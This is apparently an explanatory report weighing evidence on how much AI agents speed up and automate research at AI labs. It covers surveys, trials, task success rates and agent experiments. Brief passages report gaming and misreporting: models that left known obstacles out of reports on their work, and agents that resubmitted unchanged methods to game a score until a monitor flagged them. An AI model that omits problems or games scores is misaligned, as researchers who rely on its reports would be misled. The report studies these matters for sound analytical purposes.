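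None of this evidence gives the share of code that AI writes. Agents also use computing time to read files, run tests and start again after failing, and they do work other than coding. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, but by August technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably too. The dollar figures can also rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model. But they do establish that by October the typical researcher at OpenAI, not just a few enthusiasts, relied heavily on agents.

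There is little evidence of the actual share of code that AI writes beyond a December 2025 remark by Alexander Embiricos, who leads the product side of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He told Ars Technica, in an interview that SoylentNews reposted, that he thought "the vast majority of Codex is built by Codex". This was one manager's impression of one product. In its account of how agents are changing work, OpenAI also reports that its average engineer generates 99% of their output tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) with Codex rather than ChatGPT. That figure compares two OpenAI products and leaves out whatever engineers type themselves, so it is not the share of code that AI writes.

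### Engineers who have stopped writing code

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months. He said he didn't even make small edits by hand, and had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon, asked what share of his coding AI did, replied, "100%, I don't write code anymore." Nolan reports both statements and notes that people in the industry have reasons to hype their own tools.

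Cherny's account is good evidence that an experienced engineer could already work this way on a real product. But his situation was unusually favourable, because he runs the team that builds the agent and knows it better than almost anyone. His statement is also about product code. Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, not all of it. Cherny put the share of AI-written code across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", well above the middle of the range the company's spokesperson gave.

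Roon works in research, which makes his statement more relevant to AI progress, but he wasn't typical of his colleagues at the time. OpenAI says its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, and the $14 a day in late March is consistent with that. A little spending can still buy a lot of code, so agents may have written more of the median researcher's code than the amount suggests. But someone who had stopped writing code altogether was probably among the heaviest users. Fortune (2026) noted that the gap between heavy and typical users was still more than tenfold in August.

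The practice spread over the following months. In February, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, reported that developers at leading technology companies had largely stopped writing code line by line and now directed AI systems that did so. For example, Spotify's co-chief executive said that its best developers hadn't written a line of code since December. This too describes a company's top developers more than its average ones. Given the later figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, the January statements look like early descriptions of what became common practice at the labs by the autumn.

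### Is the code any good?

Anthropic judges code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. As evidence on whether the code works, it reports that staff have had to correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often for a year. Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude grades the sessions and counts one as successful only if Claude clearly did the job without needing corrections. The grader may miss the same bugs that Claude missed when it wrote the code. Changes in the tasks that staff hand over can also change the success rate.

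The second test depends on opinion. Many, though not all, Anthropic employees believe that Claude's code was somewhat worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. Anthropic expected Claude's code to become better than human code within a year. The employees are skilled engineers who read a lot of both kinds of code, but they work for the company that sells Claude, and it hasn't said that they judged the code without knowing who wrote it.

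Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer check each proposed code change before it can merge. A retrospective analysis found that such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. This result measures how well Claude finds mistakes in code written mostly by people, not the quality of the code Claude writes. The reviewer's practical value also depends on how many false alarms it raises.

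Researchers can test code quality more objectively by tracking what happens to code after it enters a project. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) uses 37,623 pull requests from public projects, 33,596 opened by agents and 4,027 by people. It tracks each merged change for 90 days and compares how often developers rewrite or undo it. Anthropic could run the same comparison on its own codebase, which would give stronger evidence of parity between AI and human code than a survey of staff opinion.

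OpenAI's researchers were less satisfied with their agents in the autumn. According to TechRadar, they told the company that the agents still struggled with software quality and needed close supervision, because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of human effort to correct. They use different models from Anthropic's staff and may hold them to different standards, so both accounts can be right. Hidden mistakes matter more than untidiness in research code because they can produce believable but false results.

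## Whether more code means more research done

An agent that writes 80% of a lab's code doesn't make the lab's researchers five times as productive. That would follow only if their whole job were writing code, the agent's code took none of their time, and they would otherwise have written all of it themselves. Researchers also plan, read, wait for experiments and argue about results, and agents produce a good deal of code that nobody would have written by hand.

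### What faster coding can do for a researcher

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up for a researcher whose list of tasks stays the same. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time, or 16 hours of a 40-hour week, and agents make it ten times faster. The coding now takes 1.6 hours and the other work still takes 24, so the researcher finishes in 25.6 hours, about 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 24 hours would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 40/24, or about 1.67.

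Most of this gain comes early. Coding three times faster gives an overall speed-up of 1.36, while going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster only raises it from 1.56 to 1.66. Under Amdahl's law, further improvement in coding agents matters less and less to a researcher who already has good ones.

But people change what they do when part of their work takes less time. Testing a small change to the training data might once have taken two days of programming, too long for an idea that would probably fail. If an agent can write the test in an hour, the researcher may as well run it, and a few such experiments will succeed. Amdahl's law leaves out these extra experiments because it only describes how much faster someone finishes a fixed list of tasks.

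Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one input makes up for less of another. In the model that Kwa uses, a researcher who spent a share β of their time coding and now codes g times as fast gets an uplift of [βg^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)). If σ is 0, code is useful only in fixed proportion to other work, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the uplift approaches g^β. The researcher in the example would then have an uplift of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, instead of 1.56.

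Nobody has measured σ for AI research, but the amount of code people write gives a clue. Suppose code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, and coding took half of researchers' time before AI. Even if AI freed all of that time, they could at most double their other work, so they would have reason to at most double their code. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as before. A lot of it must be code that wasn't worth the time it took to write before AI, or that isn't worth writing even now.

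Kwa worked out what an eightfold rise would imply at different values of σ, with coding at half of the time before AI:

| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ. At low σ, coding has become extremely fast but extra code adds little, so researchers move their time to other work. At high σ, coding has sped up less, but researchers spend most of their time on it because extra code is worth more. The stability is partly a coincidence, because the effect of σ cancels out when the amount of code rises by a factor of about 7.4.

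These results assume that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research and that a new line of code is as good as an old one. Both assumptions are doubtful. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, and got an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. His best guess is about 2.5.

### Lines of code and finished experiments

The eightfold figure compares lines merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Most of the rise was recent. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one obvious reason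 to write unnecessary code.

AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by a factor of 1.83, Kwa's central estimate, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4, and his model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of roughly 1.8 to 2.1. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, so the later rise to eight times can't come mainly from replacing human code with wordier AI code.

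Some of the new code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built a diagram of the dependencies between tasks in a project, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. This work has some value, or they wouldn't spend any time on it. But if a tool took one hour to build with AI and would have taken 20 hours by hand, we can infer only that it seemed worth one hour.

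Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's services by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Customers benefited, but the fixes shouldn't be counted as four extra years of research, because no one was going to spend four years on those errors.

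Finished experiments are a better sign of research progress than lines of code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, while code per contributor was several times its level before 2025. The experiment count is still limited evidence, because a record could be a small increase and experiments that are easy to run may be less informative than the ones researchers used to choose carefully. OpenAI also warned that the supply of compute may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run.

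One reader replied to Kwa that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. If the same happens in AI research, the number of experiments will rise much faster than the number of useful results. Researchers presumably tried their most promising ideas first even when code took more work to write, so the ideas they can test only with agents' help should be worse on average.

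### Review as the new bottleneck

Anthropic has already found that some of the extra code has to wait for people to read it. An engineer who used to spend four hours a week reading colleagues' changes would need 32 hours to read eight times as many lines at the same speed. A team can read less carefully, let changes queue up, or have AI do some of the reading.

Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer misses too many bugs for people to stop checking, but it can still be valuable. If it removes the simple mistakes first, human reviewers can spend their time judging whether the change makes sense.

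Kwa describes a way the problem could make itself worse. When code takes very little effort to produce, researchers may no longer have time to read it, and unread code can become more bloated. The next person who has to understand it then has more to read. A lab might not notice this added work for months, because its figures count merged lines immediately, before anyone has struggled to understand them.

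One-off research scripts often have no separate reviewer, so the researcher has to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers can now test experimental tools in one day instead of several. The gain is smaller if they then spend another day finding out why the numbers look wrong. If an experiment took three days to code and one day to check, cutting the coding to one day would only halve the total time.

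### METR's trials with developers

The most direct way to measure uplift is to time people on similar tasks with and without AI. METR did this in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the procedure. The developers chose tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the estimates came before the random assignment, METR could use them to adjust for differences in difficulty.

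Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a study in which developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the agents of 2026, so the slowdown is out of date. The misjudgment is more relevant today, because these were experts judging work they had just done on projects they knew well.

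METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the original developers, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

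METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers who valued AI most stayed out of the trial or withheld the tasks where it would have helped most. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2.

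Some developers who did submit tasks were less likely to finish the ones randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran agents in the background while they worked on something else, so it was hard to tell how long each task took. METR considers the results only very weak evidence of how much faster developers had become. It might get better data by paying more for short, intensive experiments, or by setting the tasks itself. As agents improve, measuring the speedup will become more important, but this method will become harder to use because fewer people will agree to work without agents.

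### What researchers estimate for themselves

Without a reliable trial, labs and outside evaluators have mostly asked people how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic found large gains plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

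The estimates have risen with each new model. An earlier group of heavy users at Anthropic gave a median of two times and a mean of over three times, according to material shared by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong. The Indian Express reports that by October, staff with the best internal model gave a figure of about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months before with Claude Mythos 5.

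Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the 12-fold estimates as very weak evidence. METR's reasons were that people had answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and that a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

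The March median, a fourfold uplift, is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short" of a doubling. With Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough to double the speed of research with compute unchanged. Either the staff overestimated their uplift or labour matters less than Greenblatt thinks. By the same formula, a 12-fold uplift would make research 3.9 times as fast, about double the rise in pace that METR measured in Anthropic's models. Diminishing returns could account for some of that gap.

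Redwood Research wanted Anthropic either to say what it believed about uplift, using a precise definition, or to leave such surveys out of its system cards if they revealed little. It also suggested that an outside group interview employees, managers and leaders. METR (2026) complained that an earlier staff survey had too small a sample, questions that were too coarse, and poor framing. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so the poll of 130 was at least larger.

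### Why these estimates run high, and what could make them low

People tend to report how much faster they do their tasks, which can be very different from how much more they achieve. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day on ordinary work without AI and the other four having an agent build charts that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 44 hours, or 5.5 times as long. But if the charts were worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, the researcher achieved no more than they would have in a day without AI.

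METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April about how AI affected both their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates for the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

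Seven people in METR's survey claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey wasn't representative, but it is a reason for caution about Anthropic's 12-fold figure.

Other things push estimates up. Directing an agent takes less effort than writing code, and easier work can feel more productive. The person who produces a change quickly may also overlook the time a colleague spends reviewing it. At Anthropic, the staff who get early access to the best model may be those whose work suits it most, and they are judging their employer's main product.

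People might also guess too low. Estimates of time saved miss the projects that a researcher couldn't have attempted without AI, and Anthropic limited its question to projects that staff would have worked on regardless. Some benefits also go to other people. OpenAI reports less traffic on an internal channel where researchers used to ask colleagues for help with technical problems, and one team has closed its support sessions. The colleagues who are no longer interrupted may not count this as a gain from their own use of AI.

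OpenAI instead asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. It reports median answers of 30% of their team's compute or, as a separate choice, 40% of its headcount. The sample was 101 members of OpenAI's research staff, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The sacrifices are large, but they imply a much smaller uplift than Anthropic's polls do. If everyone on a team contributes equally, the remaining 60% must each produce 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as much to make up for losing 40%. With Greenblatt's exponents, giving up 30% of compute corresponds to an uplift of only about 1.34.

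Choosing between agents and colleagues may make people think harder than giving a multiple on Slack, but the choice was hypothetical, and few people would want to call their colleagues expendable. If respondents imagined going back to older agents rather than having none, their answers also understate AI's total benefit. Infobae reports that in another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That suggests the model is worth more to them than one capable assistant, but the poll doesn't show how much more.

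METR had asked its respondents a similar question, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence too, partly because an employee's productivity mostly benefits the employer. The answers would be more convincing if respondents faced some chance of actually losing the tools. A survey could also ask employers what they would pay to keep the tools, since they receive most of the value.

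## Which research tasks AI can finish, and who supplies the ideas

Labs have begun to publish figures on how often AI agents finish the research tasks they are given. There is much less evidence on whether AI could decide which tasks are worth doing. When a researcher gives an agent a task, someone has already made that decision, and this may be the largest remaining human bottleneck.

### Success rates at OpenAI

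OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents, working on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Whether a 46% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking takes half an hour, and the researcher starts from scratch whenever the agent has failed. At a 23% success rate, delegating the task takes the researcher 2.8 hours on average, which saves almost nothing. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours. If checking takes a full hour, delegation would have lost time at March's 23% rate and saved some at October's 46%.

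To estimate success for its September report, OpenAI had an AI system classify the results of agents' sessions, and it grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. This probably favours checkable tasks, because a repaired crash leaves clear evidence, while nobody may ever confirm an agent's explanation of a disappointing experiment. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, so rates from the two reports aren't directly comparable. Both figures in the rise from 23% to 46% come from the November report.

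OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks in writing inference code (the code that runs finished models), and a team delegates equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring later makes up three quarters of its requests, the rate rises to 65.5% without any improvement in the agents. A change in tasks could also lower the rate, because people tend to give harder tasks to agents they trust. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve this, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

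Whether AI can finish a research task depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from the same study that appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
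| Writing inference code | 25% |

Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar.

These results only partly fit the view that agents do best at work that is easy to check. Engineers can test inference code for speed and correct output, yet agents did worst at it. This may be partly because mistakes in code are easy to detect, whereas a plausible but wrong answer to a technical question may pass as a success. Inference code also has to work within a large existing system, which is harder than writing a standalone program.

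OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as an AI system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition includes no required success rate or limit on human help. In the six months before that report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs such help can still be valuable, but the researcher has to stay available and understand the work well enough to notice when it goes wrong.

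### The gap between benchmarks and real work

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a system completes at a given success rate. On METR's benchmark tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about four hours in early 2026. Naam estimates the equivalent for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

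OpenAI's published rates are roughly consistent with his estimate. Success falls by 11 percentage points, from 46% to 35%, when task length doubles. If that pattern held for shorter tasks, agents would succeed on 80% of tasks that take around 20 minutes.

Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Extrapolating from the models' general capability scores gives time horizons 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap, because it estimates how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. That would explain much, but not all, of the difference. Real requests are also vaguer than benchmark tasks, which must have results that a program can score.

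The exact size of the gap is uncertain because success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer. They drop 11 percentage points each time task length doubles, so raising every success rate by 11 points would double the 80% time horizon. Naam also finds that OpenAI's time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Agents may be improving slowly at real work, or researchers may have begun giving them harder tasks of the same length.

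### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development falls at each of Epoch AI's automation levels. In August 2026, 26% was at AL4, where AI leads the work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. None was fully autonomous (AL5).

Claude did most of the rating, and it might tend to overrate its own contribution. The difference between AL3 and AL4 also depends on who made the important choices during a task, which written records may not show. If two researchers settled on an experiment over lunch and then asked Claude for it in one sentence, the record would look as if Claude had designed nearly everything.

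A constant tendency to overrate would not alone explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. But the index can exaggerate gradual change, because work counts towards the 26% only if it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest increase in Claude's role could raise them all to AL4. Anthropic could test the ratings by having the researchers who did the work independently rate a random sample of tasks.

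### Tasks with a fixed target

AI has improved fastest where someone has set a numerical target. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, so it rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

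The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original program was, so Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. Experts have already worked on a lab's main training program for years, so it has far fewer easy improvements left. Comparing the models with each other is more informative because they all started from the same program. That comparison shows very rapid progress at a task for which people supplied the goal, the measurement and the correctness checks.

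OpenAI's official rating of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 18 November, relies on similar tests. OpenAI determined that Astra was its first externally released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it. The threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a High model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, includes fully automated AI research.

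OpenAI used five tests of self-improvement:

- finding out why real OpenAI research experiments failed, from their code and logs
- writing small programs that perform a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy
- improving an already-trained model at a given task within a fixed budget
- building models for machine-learning competitions

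A person chose the problem in every test, and the last four have a numerical score. They are reasonable tests of an assistant, which is all that High requires, but we can learn little from them about whether the model could choose what to research. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too narrow to give a full picture and are adequate only when combined with experience of using the model internally.

He also quotes a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher who delegates work to an agent and relies on its summary could therefore continue with an experiment that the agent had reason to doubt.

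### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation better than a researcher. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction before returning to a useful one. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each proposal was better than the researcher's choice.

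Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, the margin of error on the second figure is about eight percentage points.

Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, about 68% would have to be poor for Mythos Preview to win half of all comparisons. That seems unlikely for skilled researchers, though many real decisions would fall somewhere between the two groups.

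Hindsight also weakens the judging. The judge knows how the researcher's choice turned out, but nobody tried Claude's suggestion. This could raise Claude's score where the researcher's choice failed and lower it where the choice worked.

These problems matter less for comparing models, because every model faced the same 129 moments and the same kind of judge. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore some evidence that Claude's judgment is improving. But the decisions were small ones within an investigation that somebody had already chosen to pursue. Anthropic plausibly argues that day-to-day research is largely a chain of such decisions, but a researcher can make each of them well and still spend six months on an unimportant question.

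### Who had the ideas at OpenAI

OpenAI asked researchers who had supplied the main ideas behind its two latest flagship models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named and said AI models had helped implement them. Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

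The second researcher's experience shows why credit is hard to divide. If an idea fails until someone modifies it, the modification may be worth as much as the idea. A human colleague who suggested the change might well become a co-author. Researchers may also forget which suggestions in a long conversation came from Codex, or prefer to think of the best ones as their own. OpenAI, by contrast, sells Codex and so has an incentive to credit it with more of the ideas. That makes the finding that people supplied most of them more credible.

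In OpenAI's usage data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced for researchers between January and August. This also suggests that agents do little of the choosing, but it is weak evidence. Choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than writing the code for it, so planning would be a small share even if agents did a lot of it.

Researchers at OpenAI generally think they still have better judgment than the agents about which directions are promising. Some complained that agents produce "AI slop", low-quality work that needs close review before anyone tries it on a larger scale. One pretraining researcher believed he was better than the agents at recognising ideas worth pursuing, but had no confidence that this would last. The change between the two models gives him some reason for doubt, though the evidence for that change is a few people's recollections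 in one part of the company.

### Agents given an open question

To run a whole project, an agent has to decide what work to do as well as do it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, so it couldn't find the answer online. People who had written the original paper, and had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's version.

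The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about finding a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the AI model, additional credit for experiments, and web access.

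The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the other 1. Both reviewers criticised the choice of experiments and the unclear writing, although they found some minor results interesting.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented computers and produced complete papers. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran them. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

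The agents' decisions were much worse. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on one method after five hours. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after tests too small to show whether the ideas worked. They also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, despite instructions to use it.

In the project on changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal would. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had also objected that six failed measures don't prove that no measure would work. The agents usually responded to criticism like this by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a different approach.

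The AI reviewers' criticisms suggest that AI may recognise poor research before it can produce good research. A reliable AI reviewer could provide a training signal for work that is otherwise hard to check, which would weaken the checkability view. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when run on one of the questions, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model, though newer models may do better.

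### Agents given a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got a very different result with agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. They asked the agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

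For each behaviour, agents first surveyed earlier research. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. They shared their results and code, so one agent could build on another's success.

Chen and colleagues designed the score so that an agent couldn't do well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others. On each of three to five benchmarks, they measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55% and a geometric mean of about 32%.

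The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. A monitoring system checked for cheating, and the researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 attempts that involved it. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. The comparison isn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if each method had a 1% chance of being excellent, 150 attempts would produce at least one excellent method 78% of the time.

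Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the results, which suggests that agents don't need a researcher's initial suggestion for problems like these. They may still need human ideas, since all the agents began by reading research that people had written.

### Why the results differ

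| | Open question | Score to improve |
|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | A research question | A specific problem and benchmarks |
| Feedback | Written criticism of drafts | A score after each attempt |
| Time to test an idea | The agent's choice, from hours to days | About 30 minutes of training |
| Ideas scored | None; reviewers graded one final paper | About 150 for each problem |
| Result | Both papers rejected | All ten problems reduced |

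A fast, reliable score makes good judgment less necessary. An agent that tries a bad method sees the low score and has lost only half an hour. With an open question, the agent has to decide for itself whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because the test was too small. The agents in the shadow evaluations made these decisions badly.

An earlier Anthropic project was closer to the second setting. Agents investigated whether a weaker AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents'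 solution didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

Much of AI development has a score of this kind. A researcher who wants to improve pretraining can train a small model and measure its prediction error. If incremental work drives most progress, as Favaro and Clark claim, agents could do a large part of AI development this way. The main difficulty is that a method may improve a small model but not a large one. A lab can't afford 150 full-size training runs to find out, so someone has to decide which results from small models to trust.

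Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a well-defined score. People also have to create the scores. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents that optimised a single benchmark produced methods that didn't generalise, so the results depended on people choosing several good benchmarks. A lab that wants its next model to improve at something nobody has measured must first work out how to measure it.

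## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

An open problem in mathematics has a precise statement, so it is clear what would count as a solution. The difficulty is finding a proof that good mathematicians have looked for and missed. Between May and November 2026, AI systems produced or helped produce proofs for a series of these problems. About a year earlier, their best-known successes were in contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, where systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard.

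| Date in 2026 | Problem | Claimed result | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős unit distance conjecture | False | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture | False | Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | A fluid's speed can become infinite | OpenAI's agents |
| 6 October | 372 families of problems | Full or partial solutions | An unreleased OpenAI model |
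| 26 October | Kakeya conjecture | True in all dimensions | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False | The same model |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills existence | The theory is mathematically sound | The same model |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | A fluid's speed can become infinite | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster |
| 20 November | Riemann Hypothesis | True | Alpöge with Claude |

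### The unit distance conjecture

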